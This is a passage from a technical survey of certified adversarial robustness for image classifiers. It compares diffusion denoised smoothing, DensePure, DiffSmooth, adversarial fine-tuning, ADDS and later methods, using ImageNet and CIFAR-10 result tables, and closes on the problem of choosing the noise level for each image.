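Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images, and the gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points towards more common noisy images. As a check, suppose a single clean value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ = 1. The noisy value then has variance 2, its score is −y/2, and the best estimate is y − y/2 = y/2, halfway between the observation and the mean.

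Networks that learn the score already existed in 2021 because they can generate images, and they are close relatives of diffusion models. Lee (2021), in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, a workshop paper, used one called NCSNv2 as a one-step denoiser. Lee trained it on 20 noise levels between 0.05 and 1.0, so a single network replaced the separate denoisers. The classifier was the same unmodified ResNet-50, and both papers drew 10,000 noisy samples per image, so the comparison comes close to isolating the denoiser. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent:

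| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without a denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With DnCNN, trained on a substitute classifier | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| With DnCNN, trained on the same classifier | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| With Lee's score network | 56 | 41 | 30 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |

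The score network gained 8 points at radius 0.5 and 10 at radius 1.0, although it had never been trained with a classifier. It was still 15 points behind noise training at radius 1.0. Two smaller experiments in the paper suggested what would help next. A score network trained on many noise levels certified more images than networks trained on one level each, and on CIFAR-10, putting a more accurate classifier behind the same denoiser raised certified accuracy. Lee attributed the second result to the denoiser not having been fitted to any particular classifier.

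### Diffusion denoised smoothing

A diffusion model generates images by undoing noise. Its training starts from a clean image x with pixel values between −1 and 1. A timestep t, drawn at random, determines how much noise to mix in:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The constant α_t falls from almost 1 at the earliest timestep to almost 0 at the last, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The model receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. That amounts to predicting the clean image, because one can subtract the predicted noise from x_t and divide by √α_t. To generate a new picture, one starts from pure noise and works back through the timesteps.

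Carlini and colleagues saw that this training produces just the denoiser that denoised smoothing requires, and that good diffusion models were already free to download. They named the combination diffusion denoised smoothing and say that it involves no new technical ideas. Only the form of the noise needs adjusting. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the image at full strength, while a diffusion model expects a dimmed image. Multiplying the noisy image by √α_t dims it and changes the variance of its noise from σ² to α_tσ². The model expects a variance of 1 − α_t, and setting the two equal gives

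σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The procedure for one image is then:

1. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ². This is the same for every image.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image and multiply the result by √α_t.
3. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep to estimate the clean image.
4. Label the estimate with an ordinary classifier and count the label as one vote.
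5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise thousands of times and compute the radius from the votes, as in CERTIFY.

For example, noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 has σ = 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and is twice as wide. Then (1 − α_t)/α_t must equal 1, so α_t = 0.5 and the scaling factor is √0.5, or about 0.71. A pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.6 on the model's scale. If the noise adds 0.9, the value is 1.5, and scaling brings it to 1.06. The scaled image consists of the original at 0.71 of its strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71, the same mixture that the model was trained on at this timestep.

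The radius has to be converted back to the 0 to 1 scale. If the lower bound on p_A is 97.7%, Φ⁻¹ of it is 2, and the radius is 1.0 × 2 = 2.0 in the model's units. Halving it gives 1.0, which matches σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for σ = 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 1.0 to choose the timestep would give α_t = 0.8, which corresponds to half as much noise, relative to the image, as is really there.

### Why a single step

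A diffusion model generates a picture over several hundred steps. At each step, it estimates the fully clean image, mixes this estimate with the current noisy image, and adds fresh noise that is slightly weaker than in the previous step. Diffusion denoised smoothing stops at the first estimate, which is blurrier than the final picture but takes only one run of the model.

Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were more accurate on these one-step estimates than on images from the full sequence. Their explanation is that the noisy copy already contains all the available information about the original, so later steps, which add fresh noise, can only lose information. The full sequence also fills in missing detail, so the denoiser ends up doing part of the classification.

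Running the full denoising sequence can reduce the certified radius, as an invented example shows. The noisy copies of a dog photograph are all compatible with two breeds, the correct one with 60% probability and another with 40%. The full sequence produces a sharp picture of one breed or the other, so even a perfect classifier gives the correct breed only about 60% of the votes, enough for a radius of 0.25σ. The one-step estimate is closer to a blend weighted towards the correct breed. A classifier that can recognize the correct breed in the blend may choose it every time, and the radius then reaches the maximum that the number of samples allows.

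The ImageNet evidence for this consists of sample pictures at σ = 1.0, in which the full sequence drifts away from the original and the classifier mislabels the result. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise blames errors that accumulate over the steps. The published measurements are for CIFAR-10, and they qualify the explanation. Carlini and colleagues replaced the random sequence with EDM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times per image. These are the accuracies on denoised CIFAR-10 images, in per cent:

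| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

Running the denoiser repeatedly is therefore not harmful in itself, and the fresh noise is more likely the cause. The Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, improved far more with the sharper images than the ViT, a transformer pre-trained on a much larger dataset. Blur seems to reduce accuracy much more for some classifiers than for others. On ImageNet, running the denoiser 35 times on each of 10,000 noisy copies would have required 350,000 runs per image, so one step was also the only practical choice.

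A further experiment helps explain why diffusion models outperform denoisers such as DnCNN that learn a single noise level. With a diffusion model trained only at σ = 0.5, the classifier labeled 60.1% of images correctly at that level. Training on σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together raised this to 68.1%. A model trained only at σ = 0.25 failed on heavier noise, with 16% of images labeled correctly at σ = 0.5. Standard diffusion training, which covers noise far above these levels, did better than the three-level training at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 but slightly worse at 1.0.

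### The ImageNet results

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-Large, a 305-million-parameter transformer classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy, without training either. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen images using 10,000 noisy samples each, and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32 on one A100 graphics card. Even if the 1.5 seconds cover a whole batch, certifying one image takes about eight minutes. The time per noisy sample is then roughly 40 times what Cohen and colleagues needed with a ResNet-50 on older hardware.

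The last row of the table gives the best earlier result at each radius. The results at 0.5 and 1 are from Boosting, which MACER tied at 0.5 with 57%, and the others are from DRT. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a radius above the sampling ceiling.

| Noise level σ | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | – | – |
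| 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Best earlier result | | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

The method gained 14.1 points at radius 0.5 and 9.7 at radius 1, but lost 10.3 at radius 3. It was roughly level at 1.5 and 2, where the differences are too small to resolve with samples of 500 to 1,000 images. Carlini and colleagues describe their method as ahead up to radius 2 and seven points behind at radius 3. Both statements conflict with their own comparison table, which includes the DRT results. The seven-point figure matches the gap to SmoothAdv, which had 20% at radius 3.

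Certification also reduced clean accuracy much less than before. At σ = 0.5, the new classifier labelled 77.1% of images correctly and certified 54.3% at radius 1. ACES had certified 35.8% at that radius, with a similar clean accuracy of 75.4%.

### Why the gain is at small radii

At radius 0.5, nearly all of diffusion denoised smoothing's gain over MACER comes from classifying more images correctly. Its clean accuracy is 82.8%, about 15 points higher than MACER's 68% at σ = 0.25. The drop from clean to certified accuracy is similar for both methods, at 11.7 points for diffusion denoised smoothing (to 71.1%) and 11 points for MACER (to 57%), so their votes are about equally lopsided on the images they get right.

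Much of the 30-point rise from Lee's 41% to 71.1% must come from the classifier. Even with a perfect denoiser, a smoothed classifier can't be more accurate than its base classifier is on clean images, which is about 76% for the ResNet-50 that Lee used and 88.6% for BEiT. Certifying 71.1% with the ResNet-50 would therefore require an almost flawless denoiser. The exact split between denoiser and classifier is unknown because Carlini and colleagues changed both at once.

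BEiT had also trained on images beyond ImageNet's own training set, while none of the earlier entries in the comparison had used extra data on ImageNet. Results on CIFAR-10 give some idea of how much this matters. With the same diffusion model as the denoiser, the Wide-ResNet without extra data certified 55.7% at radius 0.5, and the pre-trained ViT certified 63.0%. The best earlier result without extra data was 60.4%, from Boosting, and SmoothAdv reached 63.4% with extra data. Diffusion denoised smoothing therefore had no clear lead on CIFAR-10 over methods with the same access to extra data, and at radius 1.0 it certified 32.1%, compared with 39.6% for SmoothAdv with extra data.

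Extra data was not essential, however. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images, with no new photographs, raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 63.8%. Pre-training may have helped the ViT largely by making it less sensitive to the side effects of denoising, which is how Carlini and colleagues explain its advantage. Denoised smoothing also has the advantage that it can use a large pre-trained classifier unchanged, whereas SmoothAdv would require computationally intensive adversarial training of that network.

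At radius 3.0, the new classifier's main problem was certifying its correct predictions rather than recognizing images. At σ = 1.0, it labelled 60% of images correctly, compared with 40% for SmoothAdv, but only about a fifth of its correct predictions reached radius 3.0, compared with half of SmoothAdv's. Neither BEiT nor the diffusion model was trained in a way that rewarded consistent votes. Using 10,000 samples also lowered the score, because an image can then reach radius 3.0 at σ = 1.0 only if at most three samples receive another label.

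Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is heavy, the diffusion model invents content that sometimes belongs to another class. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured how denoising affects accuracy on PascalVOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects. They used the same kind of one-step denoising, at a timestep that corresponds to about σ = 1.0, and classified the results with DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model. In one example, the boat was missing from the denoised picture. Accuracy fell by about 14 points at each of the three model sizes they tried, from 97.5% to 83.5% for the largest. Very light noise barely reduced accuracy.

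A larger classifier did not reduce the loss, which is consistent with the denoiser removing or replacing information the classifier needs. But DINOv2 had not been trained on denoised images either, so unfamiliar blur could account for part of the 14 points. The CIFAR-10 experiment with EDM also suggests that blur hurt the Wide-ResNet, whose accuracy at σ = 1.0 rose by 18 points when the same diffusion model produced sharper images. The ViT's accuracy rose by only 3 points.

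Occasional inventions by the denoiser would be enough to cause the loss at radius 3. At σ = 0.25, an image can still be certified at radius 0.5 if 2% of its denoised copies look like another class. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3.0 requires a p_A of 99.87%, so an image can't be certified at that radius if the denoiser turns one copy in 500 into another class.

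## Building on diffusion models and replacing them, 2022 to 2026

Diffusion denoised smoothing denoises each noisy copy of an image in a single step and classifies it once. It did worse than older methods at radius 3.0 because it misclassified too many of these copies. Later methods tried to make the classifications more consistent by denoising each copy many times, classifying it many times, retraining the classifier, or using the original image more than once. The most recent methods don't use a diffusion model.

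### DensePure: many reconstructions of each noisy copy

The one-step estimate is blurred, while the full sequence of diffusion steps gives a sharp but random image, and the next run may show an object of another class. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, accept this randomness and reduce its effect with a second vote. For each noisy copy, DensePure does the following:

1. Find the matching timestep and scale the copy, as in diffusion denoised smoothing.
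2. Run the reverse process, the step-by-step removal of noise, down to a clean image. A shortened schedule of 10 steps keeps this affordable.
3. Repeat step 2 with fresh randomness until there are 40 reconstructions, and label each one.
4. Return the most frequent of the 40 labels as the copy's single vote.

CERTIFY then counts the votes on 10,000 noisy copies as usual. The inner vote is part of the base classifier, and the existing proof allows that classifier to be random, so the certificate still holds.

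In the earlier example of a dog photograph, the correct breed had a probability of 60%, and one reconstruction per noisy copy gave a radius of 0.25σ. With 40 reconstructions per copy, the correct breed wins the inner vote about 87% of the time, even if ties count against it, and the radius rises to 1.13σ. If the correct breed had a probability of 40%, the inner vote would choose the wrong answer more often than a single reconstruction would.

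Xiao and colleagues also worked out which reconstructions to expect. Given a noisy image z, an ideal diffusion model returns the clean image x with a density proportional to

p(x) · exp( −‖x − z‖² / (2σ²) ),

where p(x) is the density of x among natural images and σ is in the diffusion model's units. This is Bayes' rule. The first factor measures how common x is, and the second how easily noise could have turned x into z. Reconstructions are therefore mostly images that are both common and close to z.

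To see why images in high-density regions keep their label, consider only the most probable reconstruction. Let x₀ be an image with the correct label and x′ an image with another label at a distance D from it. Comparing their densities shows that x₀ remains the more probable of the two as long as z has moved from x₀ towards x′ by less than

D/2 + (σ²/D) · log( p(x₀)/p(x′) ).

If both images are equally common, the border lies halfway between them. With D = 10, σ = 1 and a log ratio of 20 in favour of x₀, the border's distance from x₀ grows from 5 to 7. Together, the borders with all the rivals enclose a convex safe region around x₀. Every other image with the same label has its own safe region, so an attacker who pushes z out of the region around x₀ still fails if z lands in one of those. The total safe region may therefore extend much further than any single one.

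The certificate uses none of this theory. Finding the largest ball inside the combined region is typically NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so Xiao and colleagues certify with ordinary randomized smoothing. DensePure's vote also differs from the theory, because it favours the label with the largest total probability over all reconstructions, which may not be the label of the single most probable image. With an exact diffusion model and a perfect classifier, the label with the largest total probability is the best possible guess from the noisy copy.

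For ImageNet, they used the same diffusion model and BEiT-Large classifier as Carlini and colleagues, and ran the one-step method again on their own 500 images. The table gives the results in per cent, with a dash for radii above the sampling ceiling:

| σ | Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | One step | 82.0 | 74.0 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.25 | DensePure | 84.0 | 77.8 | – | – | – | – |
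| 0.50 | One step | 77.2 | 71.8 | 59.8 | 47.0 | – | – |
| 0.50 | DensePure | 80.2 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | – | – |
| 1.00 | One step | 64.6 | 57.8 | 49.2 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| 1.00 | DensePure | 67.8 | 61.4 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

Measured by the best entry at each radius, DensePure gained 3.8 to 11.2 points, with the largest gain at radius 2.0. Its 25.8% at radius 3.0 was the first result from a diffusion pipeline to exceed DRT's 23.4%, though the difference is only 12 images out of 500.

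The one-step results in this table are higher than those Carlini and colleagues published, by 2.9 points at radius 0.5 and 8.9 points at radius 1.5. The larger difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given samples of 500 and 1,000 images. Comparing DensePure with the published figures would roughly double its gain at radius 1.5, from 7.6 to 16.5 points. The 7.6-point gain is the fairer figure because both results behind it come from a single team's code and images.

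A further experiment at σ = 0.25 separated the effects of the two changes. More denoising steps lowered certified accuracy without the inner vote, as Carlini and colleagues had observed, but raised it when the vote was included. The benefit of extra votes levelled off at about 40 votes. The method also raised certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61% with a Wide-ResNet-50-2, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet alone. The gain therefore does not depend on BEiT's additional training data.

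Xiao and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation. Forty reconstructions of ten steps each require 400 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy, or four million per image, while the one-step method needs 10,000 per image. They suggest a less demanding setting of ten reconstructions with two steps each, which still takes 20 times as many runs as the one-step method.

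### DiffSmooth: many classifications of each denoised copy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, timed denoising and classification separately. On one RTX A6000 graphics card, one-step denoising of 10,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image took 553 seconds, and labelling them all with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. At that speed, DensePure's denoising would take about 61 hours per image, or three and a half years for 500 images at one noise level. Because classification is much faster than denoising, DiffSmooth runs the diffusion model once per noisy copy and repeats only the classification.

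The classifier in DiffSmooth is one trained on noisy images, such as the networks of Cohen and colleagues or SmoothAdv. For each noisy copy, the method works as follows:

1. Denoise the copy with one run of the diffusion model.
2. Add m fresh draws of weaker Gaussian noise to the denoised image, with a standard deviation σ′ no larger than σ. The main experiments used m = 21.
3. Run the classifier on the m results, average its class probabilities, and return the top class as the copy's vote.

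A classifier trained on noisy images does badly on denoised ones, so noise is added back after denoising. With one-step denoising alone, a noise-trained BEiT certified 60.2% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for the ordinary BEiT. The added noise makes the input resemble the training images again, and averaging removes most of the randomness it introduces. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the noise level 0.01 or 0.02 above the one used in training also helped offset the blur left by the denoiser.

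The second round of noise helps only after denoising. With a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, adding it directly to noisy copies of ImageNet images reduced the average certified radius from 0.640 to 0.333 for σ′ = 0.25 and to 0.021 for σ′ = 0.5, because each image then carried more noise than the network could handle.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. "Noise-trained" means plain training with Gaussian noise.

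| Classifier | Denoising | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noise-trained | None | 66.4 | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | One step | 67.4 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothAdv | None | 66.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothAdv | DiffSmooth | 66.2 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |
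| BEiT, noise-trained | None | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
| BEiT, ordinary | One step | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT, noise-trained | DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

These results also help show how much the denoiser and the classifier each contributed to the 2022 record of 71.1% at radius 0.5. Replacing the BEiT classifier of Carlini and colleagues with a ResNet-50 while keeping the diffusion model lowers the result to 49.0%. Removing the diffusion model and fine-tuning BEiT on noisy photographs lowers it only to 70.2%. So nearly all of the 2022 gain at this radius came from the larger, better pre-trained classifier, though the diffusion model made it unnecessary to fine-tune BEiT for 30 epochs at each noise level.

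DiffSmooth gains more from the diffusion model. With the same noise-trained BEiT, it adds 7.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14.6 at radius 1.5 and 7.8 at radius 3.0. The best σ′ depends on the radius. At σ = 1.0, raising σ′ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered BEiT's clean accuracy from 62.0% to 50.8% but raised its certified accuracy at radius 3.0 from 20.0% to 24.8%.

With a ResNet-50, certifying one image took 564 seconds at m = 1 and 776 seconds at m = 21, so the 20 extra classifications per copy added about 38% to the time. They take longer with a classifier the size of BEiT.

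Zhang and colleagues also compared DiffSmooth with one-step denoising at an equal number of classifications, 10,000 per image. DiffSmooth must then divide its classifications among fewer noisy copies. The results for BEiT, in per cent, are:

| Method | Noisy copies | Classifications per copy | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10,000 | 1 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
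| DiffSmooth | 2,000 | 5 | 83.0 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |
| DiffSmooth | 1,000 | 10 | 83.2 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 40.3 | 34.3 |
| DiffSmooth | 500 | 20 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 59.6 | 40.3 | 31.9 |

They describe this as equal computation, but DiffSmooth used less, since fewer noisy copies also mean fewer runs of the diffusion model. Based on their timings for a ResNet-50, DiffSmooth would take about 39 seconds for 500 copies with 20 classifications each, roughly a fourteenth of the 564 seconds for one-step denoising. Even so, its certified accuracy was four to five percentage points higher at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

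Using fewer copies lowers the sampling ceiling. With 2,000 copies the ceiling is 2.70σ, or 1.35 at σ = 0.5, so radius 1.5 can be certified only at σ = 1.0, where fewer images are classified correctly. This is why DiffSmooth's result at radius 1.5 drops from 53.0% with 10,000 copies to about 40% with 2,000. Radius 3.0 cannot be certified at any of the three noise levels.

The DiffSmooth abstract reports an improvement from 36.0% to 53.0% at radius 1.5. However, the best competing method in the paper's own results had 38.4%, and the comparison leaves out DensePure, which had 54.6%. DensePure is ahead of DiffSmooth by 0.6 to 4.6 points at every radius that both report. With 500 test images, any of these differences could be due to chance, and DensePure needs 400 times as many runs of the diffusion model.

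The method comes with two theorems. The first bounds the distance between the original image and its reconstruction by the full reverse process, but the bound includes a term at least as large as the typical length of the noise, so it cannot show that denoising brings the image closer to the original. The second, more useful theorem shows that one-step denoising approximates the mean of the distribution from which DensePure draws its samples, with an error that shrinks with the diffusion model's training loss.

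In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) criticize DiffSmooth for relying on much stronger assumptions than ordinary randomized smoothing, which they call risky. The objection applies to the theorems about reconstructed images, but the certificate does not depend on them. It comes from the standard CERTIFY procedure, with the denoiser, the added noise and the averaged classifier together serving as the base classifier.

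### Training the classifier on the denoiser's errors

DensePure and DiffSmooth both add computation to every certification. Retraining the classifier moves the extra work to training, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* takes this approach. "Covariate shift" means that a classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on. A diffusion model predicts the noise in an image and subtracts it, so the denoised image is

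x + σ · (true noise − predicted noise).

Whatever the model gets wrong about the noise stays in the picture, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and the denoised image grew steadily with the noise level. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images with randomly drawn noise. The newer method looks for noise that leads to especially harmful errors:

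1. Draw Gaussian noise, add it to a training image and denoise the result in one step.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the denoised image and the gradient of that loss with respect to the noise.
3. Change every noise value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. On ImageNet the amount was 0.05 standard deviations.
4. Add the altered noise to the original image, denoise again, and train the classifier to give the result the correct label.

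Apart from details of the step, this procedure is SmoothAdv with one noise sample, because shifting the noise by some amount gives the same noisy image as shifting the original by σ times that amount and leaving the noise alone. It attacks the denoiser and classifier as one network and trains only the classifier. At σ = 0.5, a step of 0.05 changes every pixel value by about six grey levels. On a 224 by 224 image, this perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of nearly 10, several times larger than any radius that this noise level can certify with 10,000 samples.

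The ImageNet experiments used BEiT-v2 Base, a classifier with 87 million parameters, less than a third of BEiT-Large's 305 million. The table compares the three versions of this classifier with DensePure and DiffSmooth, in per cent:

| Method | Classifier | Test images | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no fine-tuning | BEiT-v2 Base | 100 | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
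| One step, fine-tuned with random noise | BEiT-v2 Base | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| One step, fine-tuned with harmful noise | BEiT-v2 Base | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| DensePure | BEiT-Large | 500 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| DiffSmooth | BEiT-Large | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

Fine-tuning on denoised images with random noise accounts for at least half of the gain at every radius, and the search for harmful noise adds the rest. At σ = 0.5, clean accuracy also rose, from 73% without fine-tuning to 76% with random noise and 79% with harmful noise, whereas SmoothAdv had lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet. It may have risen here because the classifier started out unprepared for denoised images, so fine-tuning improved its accuracy on them as well as its resistance to attacks.

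The paper claims the best results at all radii, but its ImageNet comparison includes only the two versions of one-step denoising. DensePure had higher certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The paper's 29% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 would be a record for the methods described so far, but with 100 test images the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 39%, which includes the results of DensePure, DiffSmooth and DRT. A larger test would be worthwhile because the method needs only one denoising run and one classification per noisy copy.

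The paper reports average certified radii of 1.311 for random noise and 1.367 for harmful noise at σ = 0.5. These values match its accuracy figures only if the averages exclude misclassified images, so they cannot be compared with those of other methods, which usually count misclassified images as zero. Counting them that way gives about 1.00 and 1.08, a larger improvement.

### Consulting the image more than once

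In all of these pipelines, each vote depends on a single noisy copy of the image. If that copy has lost a detail, the diffusion model has to predict it. Checking the prediction against the original image would give an attacker another way to influence the result, and the usual certificate would no longer apply.

Shpilevskiy and colleagues allow such checks by keeping account of how much each one reveals. Their method, Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing (ADDS), returns to the differential privacy on which PixelDP rested, in a newer form designed for Gaussian noise. It treats each look at the image as the private release of a noisy result. Looks with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on reveal as much together as one look with noise level σ, where

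1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four looks at noise level σ = 2 are thus equivalent to one at σ = 1, the same noise that remains after averaging four such copies. The certified radius follows from this equivalent σ as it would for a single look. Unlike with plain averaging, each look can depend on the results of earlier ones.

An earlier form of this accounting required the designer to fix every noise level in advance. A diffusion model chooses the noise for each pixel as it goes along, so ADDS adds a privacy filter, which tracks the amount revealed about each pixel and stops further looks before the total exceeds 1/σ². For each vote, the procedure is:

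1. Start from pure noise that contains nothing of the image.
2. Let the diffusion model predict a clean image, which at first is a guess.
3. If the budget allows, move the prediction part of the way towards the real image. The experiments used 80% of the way at σ = 1.0 and 1.5, and 90% at σ = 2.0.
4. Mix the result with the current noisy image, add the noise for this step, and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, finish without the real image, either in small steps or in a single denoising step, and classify the result.

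The noise added in step 4 protects the look taken in step 3. A diffusion model adds this noise anyway when it generates pictures.

The tests used BEiT-Large, 250 ImageNet images and 20 diffusion steps. In the table, "certified" is the percentage of images that CERTIFY labels correctly with any radius above zero, and "correct" also includes images for which the correct label got the most votes, but by too small a margin to certify.

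| Method | Certified, σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 | Correct, σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 | 69.6 | 55.2 | 46.8 |
| DensePure, 5 votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 | 68.4 | 55.2 | 45.2 |
| ADDS, small steps | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 | 68.8 | 58.0 | 47.6 |
| ADDS, small steps, 5 votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 46.8 |
| ADDS, single final step | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 48.0 |

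At the heavy noise level of σ = 1.5, ADDS with a single final step certifies 6.4 percentage points more images than one-step denoising, and ADDS with five votes certifies 8.4 points more. At σ = 1.0, the highest noise level in most ImageNet comparisons, one-step denoising is slightly ahead. With five votes each, ADDS and DensePure differ by at most three images out of 250, so most of the advantage of five-vote ADDS may come from voting.

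Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this pattern to a trade-off between noise and fidelity. When the budget runs out, ADDS holds a less noisy image than a one-step denoiser would receive, but the diffusion model has generated part of its content. In their example, a blurry dog might become a detailed cat. At σ = 1.0, the one-step estimate is usually clear enough already, so the reduction in noise does not justify the risk of generating the wrong content. They also found that the small denoising steps after the last look add randomness and make the votes more variable, which is why a single final step does better when there is no inner vote.

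Inner voting requires more computation and can also lower accuracy. It makes the most frequent label more frequent, which helps on easy images but can make a close decision come out wrong on hard ones. For ADDS at σ = 1.5, five votes raised the certified share from 40.8% to 46.8% but lowered the correct share from 58.0% to 57.2%.

Without voting, each noisy path takes up to 20 runs of the diffusion model. At the speed measured for DiffSmooth, 10,000 paths would take about three hours per image. In the published curves for larger radii, the version that finishes in small steps with one vote has a lead over one-step denoising that shrinks as the radius grows. But the version with a single final step stays ahead at σ = 1.5 and 2.0.

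### Doing without the diffusion model

DensePure in effect estimates the most probable label for a noisy copy by reconstructing many possible originals. Ordinary noise training aims to teach a classifier to predict that label directly from the noisy copy. The noise-trained BEiT had already matched one-step denoising with this approach.

The robust representation consistency model, presented at ICLR in 2025, uses a diffusion model's noising path, which runs from a clean photograph through increasingly noisy versions of it, to train a classifier. The model learns features (the internal values from which a network derives its label) that match between neighbouring points on the path, instead of learning to restore the pixels. If the features match all the way along, those of a very noisy copy also match those of the clean photograph. The network can then label the noisy copy in one pass, without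 producing a denoised picture.

Its developers report certified accuracy on ImageNet 5.3% higher on average than that of diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% higher at larger radii. Certification is also faster because there is no denoiser. In DiffSmooth's timings with a ResNet-50, denoising took 553 of 564 seconds, so classification alone would run about 50 times faster with a network of that size. The speedup would be smaller with a larger network.

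A method from 2026 also avoids denoising pixels. It certifies using approximate Gaussian mixtures (sums of several bell-shaped distributions) in the features of a pretrained network. It reportedly runs 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion pipelines but is less accurate than the best of them. Diffusion pipelines can get about the same speedup by using fewer noisy copies, as DiffSmooth did with 500, if the user needs only small radii.

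## Choosing the noise level for each image, 2020 to 2026

The smoothed classifiers compared so far add the same amount of noise to every image. This lowers certified accuracy, because the noise level σ that gives the largest certified radius differs from one image to the next. An easy photograph's correct label might still get 97.7% of the votes at σ = 1.0, which certifies a radius of 2.0. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies would certify only 0.95. A harder photograph's correct label might get 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, for a radius of 0.5, but lose the vote at σ = 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) tested levels from 0.125 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 with the diffusion pipeline of Carlini and colleagues, and found that the best level varied substantially between images.

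The problem is easy to miss in published results, which usually give the best certified accuracy at each radius. As with the 2019 baseline, no single classifier achieves all of these accuracies. Researchers call the curve through them the envelope. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, consider it misleading to compare an envelope with a single classifier, because the envelope assumes the right σ is already known. Choosing the best σ for each image would match or beat the envelope at every radius, since that σ certifies the image at every radius where any other σ does.

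### Optimizing σ and remembering the answers

The proof by Cohen and colleagues compares the votes on an image x and a perturbed image x + δ under the same noise. If the classifier chooses σ by looking at the image, an attacker who changes the image may also change σ. Suppose x gets σ = 1.0 and a certified radius of 2.0. A perturbation of length 0.1 might switch the choice to σ = 0.25, where another label wins. The theorem still guarantees the outcome of the vote on the perturbed image at σ = 1.0, but the classifier now uses σ = 0.25.

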